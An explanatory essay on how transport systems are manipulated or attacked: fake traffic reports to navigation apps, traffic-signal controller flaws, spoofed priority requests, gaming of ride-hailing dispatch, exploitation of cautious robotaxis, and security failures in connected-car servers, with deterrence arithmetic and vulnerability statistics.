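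In 2016 Gang Wang, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, a study of Waze. Waze could not reliably verify that a device was where it reported being, or that it was a phone. The researchers showed that a single simulated device could report false congestion and accidents, causing Waze to reroute real users around them. With many simulated devices, they could also track individual users, which was arguably worse.

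The researchers reported the flaws to Waze, which Google owned, and worked with it on fixes. Waze stopped the app from sharing a user's position while it ran in the background. After press reports about the study in April 2016, Waze said it had added safeguards against simulated vehicles. The researchers proposed a more thorough defence, in which phones that pass each other on the road record the meeting. Over time, real phones record meetings with many other real phones, while simulated ones are linked mostly to each other. The researchers tested this only in simulation, and it creates its own privacy problem by recording who was near whom.

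In a video published in February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones along nearly empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Proof that each phone was genuine and in the right place wouldn't have helped, because all 99 were. The trick worked because Google Maps took many slow phones on a road to mean many slow vehicles. All the reports came from one handcart, so they broke the reputation formula's second condition, independence, while those in the Waze study broke the first, costly identities.

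Google replied good-humouredly that it could already tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, but hadn't "quite cracked" travel by wagon. It didn't announce a specific repair, and perhaps none was urgent, because the trick needed someone to pull a cart full of phones and affected one street at a time. Someone at a desk could have used simulated devices to affect many places at once.

Google had dealt with spam and fake accounts for well over a decade by then, so unfamiliarity with attackers doesn't explain these weaknesses. A traffic service needs reports from people it doesn't know, and stricter checks would leave it with fewer reports. The most decisive step is to stop using data from users altogether. To protect people in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Google turned off the live traffic display there and stopped accepting users' edits to the map.

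Later errors have not always involved an attacker. On 29 May 2025, at the start of a holiday weekend, Google Maps showed open motorways across Germany as closed, and drivers who believed it crowded onto other roads. Google cited a technical issue. A successful flood of false reports would have affected those drivers in the same way.

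## Traffic signals and other systems that decide who goes first

A traffic signal controls who may move, while a navigation app can only suggest a route. Many signals now give green time to whoever appears to be waiting instead of following a fixed timetable. This saves a lot of time when the information about who is waiting is true, but it also gives road users a reason to exaggerate how much traffic is waiting.

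### How a junction shares out green time

A controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet, runs the lights at a junction. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) explains that the simplest controllers use preset timings. Others keep the main road green until a sensor detects a car on the side street, or adjust how long each road stays green to suit the traffic. Most American detectors are either video cameras or buried wire loops that sense a car's metal body.

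Suppose a side street has a minimum green of 8 seconds and a maximum of 40. Each car that crosses the detector while the light is green extends it by 3 seconds. When no car arrives in time, or the green reaches its maximum, the controller changes the light to yellow and then red. Engineers set the maximum to be fair to the cross street, but it also limits how long false detections can extend the green, here to 32 extra seconds per cycle.

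Signal priority also lets vehicles request green time. The controller can reject a request from a bus that is on time, but it usually interrupts the normal sequence for an ambulance.

Somebody else pays for this in waiting time. Say a bus request keeps the main road at red for 40 seconds instead of 30. Cars arrive there every 4 seconds, and after the light changes they leave every 2 seconds. With the normal red, the queue grows to 7.5 cars on average and disappears after a minute, counted from the start of the red. With the longer red, it grows to 10 cars and takes 80 seconds to disappear. The total waiting time rises from

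½ × 7.5 × 60 = 225 car-seconds to ½ × 10 × 80 = 400 car-seconds.

If the bus carries 40 people and saves 50 seconds, its passengers save 2,000 seconds in total, far more than the total of 175 seconds lost by cars on the main road. A lone driver who pretends to be a bus saves only 50 seconds and causes the same total delay.

### The hardware that prevents conflicting greens

Controllers can fail, so American junctions have a separate safety device, called a malfunction management unit, between the controller and the lights. Its circuit board has the permitted combinations of lights physically wired into it. If the controller signals green to crossing roads at the same time, or makes a yellow or red too short, the unit sets the lights to a safe pattern such as flashing red. They stay that way until a technician visits.

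Software can't change the wiring, so an attacker who hijacks the controller over a network still can't create conflicting greens. But the unit allows any safe combination, even unfair or useless ones, such as a red light in every direction, a green too short to clear the queue, or a string of greens for one favoured driver.

An attacker can also trip the units on purpose, and Ghena and colleagues point out that someone could do this remotely, faster than technicians could visit the junctions to reset them. Repair crews are sized for faults that trip one unit at a time. If an agency has four technicians and each reset takes an hour including the drive, resetting 100 junctions would take 25 hours.

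Even so, this device was the best defence the researchers found, and safety engineers had built it without attackers in mind. It works because it is isolated from the controller's software. By contrast, in a full-body scanner that some of the same researchers had studied, software could override the electronic safety controls. The override would rarely matter in an accidental fault, but an attacker could use it deliberately.

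### An authorised test in Michigan

Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a working traffic signal network with permission from the road agency that ran it. The agency, which asked to remain anonymous, had just under 100 signals spread over a large area and linked them by radio because cables would have cost too much. The researchers assumed that an attacker could buy radio equipment but couldn't open the roadside cabinets.

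The researchers found that the radio links had no encryption, the devices still used their factory usernames and passwords, and the controllers ran software with a known security hole. Together, these flaws let an attacker who got into the network at one point send commands to any junction on it. The researchers confirmed this by changing the lights at a real junction. The network had nearly 100 lights, and MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan’s Traffic Lights* (2014) reported that the researchers had hacked into that many, but they did not change them all.

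The agency could not have fixed everything itself. One of the controller's passwords couldn't be changed, and changing the passwords on some of the radios broke the software used to configure them. The controller's manufacturer had already fixed the known vulnerability in an update, but the update notes didn't mention the fix, and the researchers learned of it only by asking.

Ghena and colleagues blamed "a systemic lack of security consciousness" rather than any single device or decision. The manufacturer replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security". The researchers took this reply as a clear example of the problem. The reply also suggests a commercial explanation, since a company whose customers ask only for compliance with a standard has little reason to pay for anything more.

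Cesar Cerrudo, another researcher, had found similar weaknesses in a different company's traffic sensors, which suggests that the problem extended beyond one network. Some of the sensors were buried in the road, where they were hard to update. Cerrudo told MIT Technology Review that hardware makers were repeating mistakes that software companies had made ten years earlier. If Cerrudo was right, the hardware makers should have largely caught up by the mid-2020s.

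### Six controllers, ten years later

Florida's transport department paid for a test of roughly that prediction. In *Mitigation of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities for Traffic Control Infrastructure*, Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined six controller models from six manufacturers and found 20 vulnerabilities, which they reported to the manufacturers in August and September 2024.

The figures below count categories of weakness, such as missing encryption or outdated software, so one entry may cover several bugs. The "earlier" column comes from a previous Florida project.

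| Manufacturer | Earlier version | Latest public version | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econolite | 6 | 3 | Supplied a preview release, which the researchers tested and found fully repaired |
| Q-Free | 7 | 1 | Promised a repair by mid-2025 |
| Cubic | 7 | 4 | Acknowledged everything and promised repairs by early 2025 |
| Oriux | 5 | 5 | Replied after the deadline and gave dates for only some repairs |
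| Yunex | 6 | 6 | Promised some updates without a date and left other risks to customers |
| McCain | 3 | 1 | Acknowledged the email but never answered the findings |

The total fell from 34 to 20, but two manufacturers had made no progress by this count. Two of the six latest versions still had default login details that anyone could find online, the weakness that Ghena and colleagues had called the simplest to fix. The report appeared in July 2025, after the promised dates had passed. It confirms only Econolite's repair from a new release, and that release wasn't yet publicly available.

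Q-Free's single remaining weakness also makes the product look better than it is. The researchers first found four weaknesses, three of which disappeared when they updated the operating system. They had tried to install that update earlier by following the company's instructions, but failed until a technician helped. A small road agency with no security specialists could easily have given up.

Twenty is probably an undercount, because the researchers wrote their standard tests for technicians without security training and left out any that would have been unreasonably hard for manufacturers to pass. One good test floods the controller with network traffic. The controller passes if the lights keep working normally, even if its screens and web pages stop responding.

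Kourtellis and colleagues blame the slow progress on a history without networks, obscure equipment and a reluctance to adopt new technology. During a demonstration in 2024, staff at the state's testing laboratory gave another reason, that the industry's communication standards still required an old protocol that was insecure by design. The manufacturer in Michigan had given the same excuse ten years earlier, and it was still partly true.

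### Cyclists and ambulances that weren't there

The Netherlands has had two cases in which the controller worked as designed and the false information came from outside.

In 2020, ten Dutch councils had traffic signals that could turn green in time for an approaching cyclist whose smartphone app reported the bicycle. Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, two researchers at the security company Zolder, showed that the system accepted reports of cyclists who didn't exist. According to DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app*, Neelen said the lights hadn't verified where requests came from, and the flaw might have affected more than 100 lights. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that lights stayed green as much as possible even though hardly any cyclists were there.

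Talking Traffic, the partnership of local authorities and app makers behind the system, replied that the apps could not have caused green lights in conflicting directions. That addressed safety but not delay, since fake cyclists could still hold up other traffic. The partnership took the apps offline to improve them. There seems to be no public account of the repair or any independent test of it.

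The other case involves the radio system that Dutch ambulances, fire engines and buses use to request signal priority. In October 2024 the researcher Alwin Peppels showed that an outsider could imitate these requests. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* reported that tens of thousands of traffic lights were vulnerable but newer types were not. The radio system dates from 2005, according to heise's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*. Car makers were already selling remote keys with constantly changing codes in the 1990s, so the radio system's designers could have known how to block fake requests.

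heise presents the replacement as a response to Peppels, but Computable reports that it began in 2016 and should finish in 2030. Peppels therefore drew attention to a repair that was already under way and very slow. The work at each junction is not the main obstacle, because the receiver often has its own box and the lights can stay.

The vehicles are harder to convert. DOVA's *Prioriteitsverlening voor openbaar vervoer via intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties (iVRIs)* (2023), a document from the cooperative of Dutch public transport authorities, sets two conditions for retiring the old radio. The new system must prove equally good in practice, and every public transport vehicle that uses the junction must be connected to it. Few vehicles were connected at the time. An attacker can fake a request as easily at a junction that accepts both kinds as at one that accepts only the old kind, so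 converting 95% of the buses on a route adds no security until the other 5% are converted too.

As of December 2025, DOVA's *Concessiebijlage datasets OV* (2025) still listed the old radio among the uses of the authorities' shared data. The published completion date is still 2030, when the system would be 25 years old.

DOVA says authentication and other controls throughout the chain make misuse of the new system "not possible". That is too strong, because the driver of a real bus could still falsely claim to be late.

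### One false car in the plan

V2X messages let a controller predict when each car will arrive, which a wire loop can't do. But they can also describe a car that isn't there, whereas triggering a loop takes a real car.

In 2018 Qi Alfred Chen, Yiheng Feng and colleagues published *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. They studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and tested at real junctions in Arizona and California. I-SIG uses V2X messages to predict when vehicles will arrive, then chooses the signal timing that should minimise total delay. In earlier tests it had cut delay by 26.6%.

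The researchers found that false data from a single vehicle could raise the delay under I-SIG by as much as 68.1%. Relative to a junction without the system, this gives

(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) = 1.234,

so drivers were 23.4% worse off than if nobody had installed it. In the worst case, one approach to the junction jammed completely. During the jam, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

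One car could have this much effect because I-SIG was designed to serve every reported vehicle within a short signal plan, so a report of a car that didn't exist could distort the timing for all the real ones. When few cars on the road were equipped to report, the system also had to estimate how many unequipped cars were queuing around them. A single false report could then lead it to plan for a whole line of traffic that wasn't there.

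These figures come from simulated traffic at a junction with a real layout. The attacker had a vehicle with genuine V2X credentials and knew how the software worked, and the system had no misbehaviour detection. A physical detector on each approach would probably have exposed the worst of the false data, and Chen and colleagues suggested using roadside sensors this way.

Later simulations varied the assumptions. In a separate 2018 paper, Feng and colleagues studied false data in both conventional and V2X-based signal control. The effect on delay varied greatly between attacks, and some attacks improved traffic. In 2021 Shihong Huang and colleagues modelled an attacker who doesn't know the software but learns to approximate it from its behaviour. This threat is more realistic because a road agency can keep its software secret but can't hide how its lights behave. The 68.1% is best read as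 what a well-informed attacker could achieve against an undefended junction, not as a forecast for a typical one.

### When a false claim pays

Chen's attacker wanted a traffic jam. Most people who lie to a traffic light would simply want to get home sooner, and designers can influence them without making lies impossible. A false claim does not pay if

gain < chance of detection × penalty.

A driver who values time at €12 an hour and saves ten minutes by faking priority on the way to work gains €2. If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty must exceed €200 to deter the driver. Raising the chance to 10% lowers the necessary penalty to €20.

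Banning cheats from the priority system is not enough by itself. If each false claim has a 1% chance of being detected, a cheat makes 100 false claims on average before being banned, and collects about €200.

High penalties also need accurate detection. Suppose a bus company makes 10,000 honest requests a day and the checks wrongly flag one in 1,000. With automatic fines of €200, the company would pay €2,000 a day in undeserved fines and would soon stop asking for priority. It would be better to use the flags to select cases for a person to examine.

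A severe penalty does little to deter people if police charge a minor offence instead, as happened in Longmont, Colorado. In 2006 police there caught a driver who had used a device to imitate an emergency vehicle's request for a green light. The driver had reportedly bought it for about $100 and used it for two years, until the city's traffic engineers noticed that something kept interrupting their signals. The fine was $50. Together, the device and the fine cost about 30 cents a day over roughly 500 working days, less than almost any commuter would pay for a run of green lights. Congress had made such use a federal crime the year before, with a penalty of up to six months in prison.

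Authentication helps because it identifies the crew making a request. If an ambulance crew requests a green light on the way to lunch, a supervisor can find out by comparing the request with the dispatch records. The Dutch cyclist app didn't identify its users, so nobody could be penalised for a false request, and even a tiny gain was reason enough to send one.

Deterrence doesn't work on attackers who can't be caught, such as those in another country, or on those who want the disruption enough to accept any fine. Designers have to limit the damage these attackers can do, for example by capping the extra green time available at a junction each hour.

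### Drivers who play the dispatch system

Ride-hailing companies also decide who goes first, and their drivers have learned to exploit the rules without breaking into any system. An app raises fares when requests outnumber available drivers, which is known as surge pricing, and it counts offline drivers as unavailable. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and studied their online forum. They reported in 2017 that some drivers agreed to log off together until the price rose. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor permitted.

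In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Washington's Reagan National Airport logged off in this way several times a night, shortly before flights landed. Under the deterrence condition, this is hard to stop because the chance of a justified penalty is close to zero. Drivers may log off whenever they like, so even a company that records every log-off has trouble proving that any particular one was dishonest.

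Changing the rules can work better than catching people who exploit them. Drivers at airports usually wait in a queue, and a driver at the front who has waited an hour may refuse a $12 ride if a $60 one could come up in ten minutes. Passengers going a short distance then wait while one driver after another declines. In 2021 Francisco Castro, Hongyao Ma and colleagues proposed offering declined trips to randomly chosen drivers progressively further down the queue. A driver near the back will gladly take a short trip to skip the rest of the wait. This approach doesn't require detecting or punishing anyone, and in simulations based on Chicago data it increased both completed trips and revenue.

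Surge pricing had a similar flaw. If a surge doubles all fares, it adds $10 to a $10 trip and $50 to a $50 trip, so drivers have a strong reason to reject short trips while it lasts. Nikhil Garg and Hamid Nazerzadeh showed mathematically that such multipliers can reward drivers for turning trips down, and that adding roughly the same amount to every trip largely removes the problem. Uber adopted such a scheme, but it does nothing about coordinated log-offs, because all the drivers still gain when the surge rises.

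Uber and its rivals depend on information from people who profit from distorting it. These companies employed specialists to fight fraud, so inexperience is a poor explanation for these weaknesses, as it is for those in Google's traffic reports.

### Stepping out in front of a robotaxi

People can exploit a cautious robotaxi without sending it any message. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) models a pedestrian and a driver who want the same piece of road as players in a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians usually wait for a human driver, who may be drunk, distracted or in a hurry. Once they know that a self-driving car reliably stops, they can cross whenever they like.

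The condition for crossing has the same form as the one for lying to a traffic light. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian a wait worth €0.10, and the pedestrian would put the cost of being hit at €1 million. Crossing pays if the chance that the car fails to stop is below

0.10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Few people would trust an unknown human driver that far. The safer robotaxis become, the more often it makes sense for pedestrians to step out in front of them, and the slower their passengers travel. Millard-Ball expected self-driving cars to be slow in city centres for this reason, and thought cities might respond with fences or stricter enforcement against pedestrians.

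Early field evidence gave his prediction little support. For a 2016 study, researchers at Stanford disguised a driver as a car seat, so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and watched 67 people encounter it. Most crossed much as they normally would. But they had never encountered such a car and had no reason to rely on it to drive cautiously, whereas the model is about people who have learned what the car will do.

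San Francisco, where robotaxis later became common, provides better evidence. In 2023 protesters found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they published videos of stranded cars. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. A human driver could have backed away or threatened to call the police. These incidents show that people exploit robotaxis' caution, but nobody seems to have published how often this happens per mile, or how much ordinary pedestrians delay robotaxis by stepping out in front of them.

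In both incidents, the men in front of the car were also more hostile than the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model, who only wants to cross. They gained from the delay itself, so slowing down the car did not discourage them. The robotaxi's cameras may deter such people better than its driving does, provided the police act on the recordings.

For ordinary crossings, the operator can change how the car drives. Waymo said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because giving way too readily was disrupting traffic. This need not make them more dangerous, because an assertive car can still stop for anyone who steps into the road. If it moves off promptly while a pedestrian is still hesitating at the kerb, the pedestrian only loses the time they hoped to save. However, the car has to judge within a second or so whether a pedestrian is hesitating or about to cross. Waiting unnecessarily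 would delay it by a few seconds, whereas moving off when the pedestrian is about to cross could kill them.

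## Manufacturers' servers, phone apps and remote control of vehicles

Someone who takes over a manufacturer's servers may be able to unlock every car the company has connected, because those servers control which customer can send commands to which car.

### One unlock request, check by check

If a friend needs a bag from the parked car while the commuter is at work, the commuter can tap "unlock" in the app. The phone is too far away to reach the car directly, so the app sends the request through the manufacturer's servers.

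When the commuter logged in to the app weeks ago, a login service checked the password and gave the phone a token, a temporary digital pass that identifies the customer to the manufacturer's other servers. The app now sends the token and the car's identification number to the back end. The unlock command then reaches the car through the telematics unit, like the heating command.

| Where | What it should check | What a failure can expose |
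|---|---|---|
| Login service | Is this really the customer? | One account if a thief guesses a password, every account if someone takes over the service |
| Back end | May this customer unlock this car? | Every car the back end can reach |
| Telematics unit | Did the back end send this command, and is it new? | Every car with the same unit |
| Control unit | Is this command safe at the moment? | A moving car, if the command is one that only suits a parked one |

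The login service establishes who a user is, but the back end must separately check what that user is allowed to do. In late 2022 Sam Curry and other researchers reported that a connected-car service run by SiriusXM and shared by several manufacturers accepted commands from anyone who knew a car's identification number, which is visible through the windscreen of most cars. SiriusXM fixed the flaw within a day. Forrester's *Vehicle Security* notes that the flaw had a broad impact because the service was so widely used, and that flaws in similar interfaces soon turned up at 16 manufacturers.

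Remote access to a vehicle also has to end when the user no longer has a right to it. In 2017 Charles Henderson, who led a security team at IBM, said he could still locate and unlock a car years after trading it in. His login was valid, but nobody had removed the car from his account. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, raises the same issue for company fleets when a driver leaves or a service provider's contract ends.

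The car authenticates the manufacturer's servers, not the person using the phone app, so an intruder who gets past the login service can send commands that the car will accept as valid. Stronger authentication on the CAN bus wouldn't prevent this.

Manufacturers could design cars to accept only commands authenticated with a secret key held on the owner's phone. The back end would only pass these commands on, so an intruder on the servers could block them but not create them. However, if customer service can remotely register a replacement for a lost phone, an intruder may be able to do the same. The manufacturer could require the owner to register the new phone inside the car with the physical key, but then customer service couldn't help someone who had lost both phone and key.

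A limit on the rate of commands is easier to add. If a million owners each unlock their car remotely twice a week, the back end handles about 200 unlock commands a minute on average. With a limit of 1,000 a minute, few owners would notice a delay, but an intruder would need almost 17 hours to unlock the whole fleet. That would give the manufacturer time to detect the attack and shut the service down.

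### A default password on the login servers

On 7 November 2026 Curry and Shubham Shah published an account of how they had taken over customer accounts at two car brands, which they left unnamed at the manufacturers' request. According to *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026), both brands ran their customer logins on the same commercial software, and its administration page still accepted the default password. The software company's guidance was to remove or protect that page before putting the system into use.

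In early 2026, the researchers took over a test account, logged in through the ordinary app, and unlocked and started a test car with its owner present. They could also see the car's location. They did not demonstrate control over steering or brakes.

They wrote that they could have done the same with any customer account on the affected servers. They didn't test this on strangers' accounts, but the conclusion is reasonable because the servers they controlled handled everyone's logins. The number of cars at risk isn't public.

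Both manufacturers fixed the problem about two hours after the report and replaced the affected credentials. A mistake on a central server can expose a whole fleet, but the manufacturer can also fix it there without bringing vehicles into a garage. The servers were already exposed before the report, though, and an intruder who found the password then would have had no reason to report it.

The researchers mentioned no malicious use, but Mascellino points out that they didn't say whether they had checked for any. The lack of complaints from owners would be weak evidence that there was none, because an owner's app stayed logged in after someone else changed the account's details, so the owner might not have noticed.

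The case is better evidence of carelessness than of a car maker's unfamiliarity with attackers, because a login server is ordinary business software and companies in every industry leave default passwords in place. The mistake does keep recurring in transport, though, and traffic signal equipment in Michigan and Florida had the same weakness.

### Staff access to every Subaru

In November 2024, Shah and Curry found a similar problem in a Subaru website for employees. Through it, they could reach customer accounts and connected cars throughout the United States, Canada and Japan. They could unlock and start a car, and see its location each time the engine had started over at least the past year. They tested this on cars belonging to family and friends who had agreed. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and the researchers reported no malicious use.

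The repair kept outsiders from using employees' accounts, but employees kept their access. Subaru told the magazine *Wired* that some staff need location data, for example to direct emergency services to a crash. That requires only the car's current position, yet a car that starts four times a day leaves a record of 1,460 positions in a year. If Subaru deleted positions after a week, an intruder or a curious employee would find only 28 per car. The company could also let staff open a car's record only after a crash alert or a call from the owner.

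### The movements of 800,000 electric cars

The Volkswagen Group left data from around 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas openly accessible on the internet for several months (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*). The data included GPS positions and owners' email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. It could not be used to unlock a car, but the leak was in some ways harder to repair than a flaw that lets attackers do so. The fault was in a cloud service that collected data from cars on the road. Ethical hackers at Germany's Chaos Computer Club found it after a tip from a whistleblower, and the leak became public in December 2024.

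gHale reports that the company closed the leak before attackers exploited it. No evidence of misuse has emerged, but nobody would see a sign of it on a car, since a person who copies a file from a server leaves the car untouched. The server's access records are the main evidence, and the company holds those. Once a manufacturer repairs a flaw in its unlock service, strangers can no longer use it. Someone who has copied a record of where a driver sleeps can use it until the driver moves house.

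*Der Spiegel*, the German magazine that broke the story, reported precise locations for about 460,000 of the cars, including some that belonged to politicians and the Hamburg police. Positions for Volkswagens and Seats were accurate to about 10 centimetres, but those for Audis and Skodas only to about 10 kilometres. The group could evidently run its service for Audis and Skodas without precise positions. The leak would have revealed much less if the group had rounded the positions for all four brands.

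### What 413 reported flaws measure

These cases don't show how common such flaws are. The best-known attempt to count them is a study of 413 automotive software flaws by Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026.

*Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes an analysis of reports from January 2022 to September 2024 in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, cross-checked against other sources. The analysis classified the flaws by severity, affected software and the development stage at which each arose. The largest group, 36.2%, was in external applications. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%. Nordqvist reports that about 45% of the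 flaws were rated high severity.

The University of Gothenburg's press release *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* announced a shift in security flaws from cars' own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to them. Basu said the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with earlier research covering 2010 to 2019. The team also applied the earlier research's method to the newer reports and still found an increase, so a change in how the flaws were sorted can't explain all of it.

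A share can also grow because everything else shrinks. We can check this against an earlier analysis by two members of the team, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025). They searched the same database for automotive terms and removed false matches by hand, such as reports that called a web page a "vehicle" for an attack. They found 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024 and assigned each to one of eight parts of the connected-car system. Their yearly figures add up as follows.

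| Software affected | 2018–2021 | 2022–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| External applications | 64 (6%) | 168 (32%) |
| Chips and embedded software | 903 (80%) | 118 (22%) |
| Everything else | 163 (14%) | 244 (46%) |
| Total | 1,130 | 530 |

External applications' share of reports rose more than fivefold, while the number of reports about them rose less than fourfold, from 16 a year to 61. The rest of the increase in share came from a steep fall in chip reports. If chip reports had continued at their earlier rate of about 226 a year, external applications would have reached a share of only about 16%.

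Reports of chip flaws can fall without chips becoming safer. The 2019 peak came largely from flaws in the products of one manufacturer, Qualcomm, and Basu says that chip makers differ in how openly they report flaws. The count also depends on the search method. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025) searched for the names of affected chips as well as for words in the descriptions, because a description may not mention that a chip is used in cars. Basu and Staron had relied on the descriptions, and their count of chip flaws fell from 209 in 2021 to one in the first nine months of 2024. A change in how companies word their reports could explain part of that fall.

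The two analyses also give different totals for the same 33 months, 530 flaws in the earlier one and 413 in the later one. The shares for external applications and chips are similar in both, so they are probably more reliable than the totals. *Shifting Gears 2025 Automotive Cybersecurity Report* (2025), from the security company VicOne, places 83% of flaws on board the vehicle. That share may be higher because the report covers a decade, as Basu and Staron's figures also put 75% on board over their full seven years, compared with 48% since 2022.

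All these counts depend on where researchers look. Suppose a phone app and a brake control unit each contain 20 unknown flaws. Anyone can download the app, and researchers find half of its flaws. Few people have a spare brake unit and the equipment to study it, so researchers find only one of its flaws. The app then appears ten times as insecure as the brakes. If the manufacturer starts paying rewards for flaws in the app, the number of reports rises, even though the app gets safer with each repair. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026), a study of flaws found in hacking competitions, also analyses the participants' skills, which is sensible because a team of web specialists will mostly find web flaws.

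Counts also give every flaw the same weight. "External applications" includes charging, car rental and dealership software, so a flaw in a rental firm's booking page counts as much as one that could unlock a fleet. The most serious back-end failures, such as the flaw in Subaru's employee website and the default password on the two brands' login servers, may be missing from the count. The database mainly lists flaws in products that customers install, and a manufacturer that repairs its own server usually has no need to register the flaw.

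The kinds of flaw are better evidence of inexperience than the totals. Basu and Staron counted 10 cases of SQL injection from 2018 to 2021 and 77 from 2022 to September 2024. In SQL injection, a website runs a visitor's text as a command to its database. Web developers have known how to prevent this for more than two decades, and Basu advises car makers to learn from them. But websites in industries that have been online longer still have the same flaw, so the increase alone doesn't show that car makers are worse at preventing it.

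There is much less evidence of actual attacks. According to Öz, only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That number is a minimum, because a flaw can be listed only after someone notices an attack. The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code). One vulnerable library can affect many products, but Nordqvist cautions that its presence in a project doesn't prove that any car contains an exploitable version.

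### Remote access that works as intended

Suppliers don't need to break in to reach a vehicle remotely, so the owner has to trust them to use their access well.

Over-the-air updates are the most powerful form of this access, because they can change what the vehicle does. The manufacturer signs the software, and the car checks the signature before installing it. This check blocks software from anyone else, but it doesn't catch the manufacturer's own mistakes. In October 2025 a mistake in an update from Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, caused some Jeep plug-in hybrids to lose power, in some cases while people were driving them. Stellantis withdrew the update and issued a repair.

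Manufacturers can limit such accidents by updating a few cars first. Suppose a faulty update disables one car in 500. Among the first 1,000 cars, the manufacturer should expect two failures, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

If it then stops, it has stranded about two drivers instead of 2,000 in a fleet of a million. But a trial works less well against sabotage by a company insider, who can keep the harm from appearing during the trial.

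The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter tested this kind of access in 2025. It took two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, into a mountain chamber that blocked outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, and that this gave it access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no over-the-air updates.

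The access Ruter demonstrated would let Yutong strand a bus but not drive it, and Ruter reported no evidence that Yutong had ever misused it. Many manufacturers outside China have similar access to their vehicles, including the tractor maker that disabled stolen machines in Ukraine. Testing a bus cannot show how likely a government is to force a supplier to misuse that access.

Buses without remote updates take longer to receive security repairs. If an operator has 300 buses and its workshop can update ten a day, a repair takes a month, while a remote update could reach them all overnight. Ruter planned stricter requirements for new buses and a delay on incoming signals, so that it could examine updates before they reached the vehicles. It would probably struggle to find well-hidden sabotage in a large piece of software, but with control over timing it could update a tenth of the fleet first,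 and the rest would keep running if the update went wrong. Ruter also found that the buses were easy to disconnect from the internet, and drivers could then continue the service.

Remote staff who help robotaxis have another kind of access. Waymo says that these workers respond to a car's requests for information or suggest a route, and that the car still makes the driving decisions. If an intruder took over a worker's account, the car could still avoid hitting a pedestrian. An account used for remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance, would give an intruder much more power. Remote driving also needs a fast connection, because a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres during a 0.2-second delay.

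At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo said that some of its remote assistants worked in the Philippines, and a senator raised security concerns. The assistants' location probably matters less than the limits on what their accounts can make a car do, because someone could also bribe or trick a worker in California.

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first. The company said that a surge of these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

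Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Staff then receive 500 requests an hour, and 20 people can handle 1,200. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, staff receive 12,000 requests an hour and the company needs 200 people. An attacker who caused the same confusion across a city would create the same backlog without breaking into Waymo's servers. More staff would help, as would cars that can pull over safely while they wait for an answer.

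## What criminals have done

There is no public record of a thief using a manufacturer's servers to unlock a whole fleet, but in 2011 Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues described a similar crime in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. In their scenario, a thief remotely compromises as many cars as possible instead of choosing one on the street. Each car would report its position and its identification number, which reveals the make, model and year. The thief could then pick out the valuable cars to steal, or instead sell the access to other thieves, who might order a recent BMW near a particular street corner. Crime against desktop computers had already developed this way, from single break-ins to markets in hijacked machines. The researchers called the scenario hypothetical and knew of no real attacks at the time.

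### What the police found instead

The forecast was right about the division of labour. On 10 October 2022, police in France, Spain and Latvia arrested 31 people over the theft of keyless cars made by two French manufacturers. They searched 22 places and seized assets worth about €1.1 million, according to a Europol statement that Schneier (2022) quotes in *Hacking Automobile Keyless Entry Systems*. The Record's *European gang that sold car hacking tools to thieves arrested* reports that the suspects included software developers, resellers and the thieves who used the hacking tool on the street. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it was unclear whether the group mainly sold the tool to other gangs or used it itself.

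The group sold a tool, though, rather than access to cars that somebody had already compromised, so buyers still had to go to each car.

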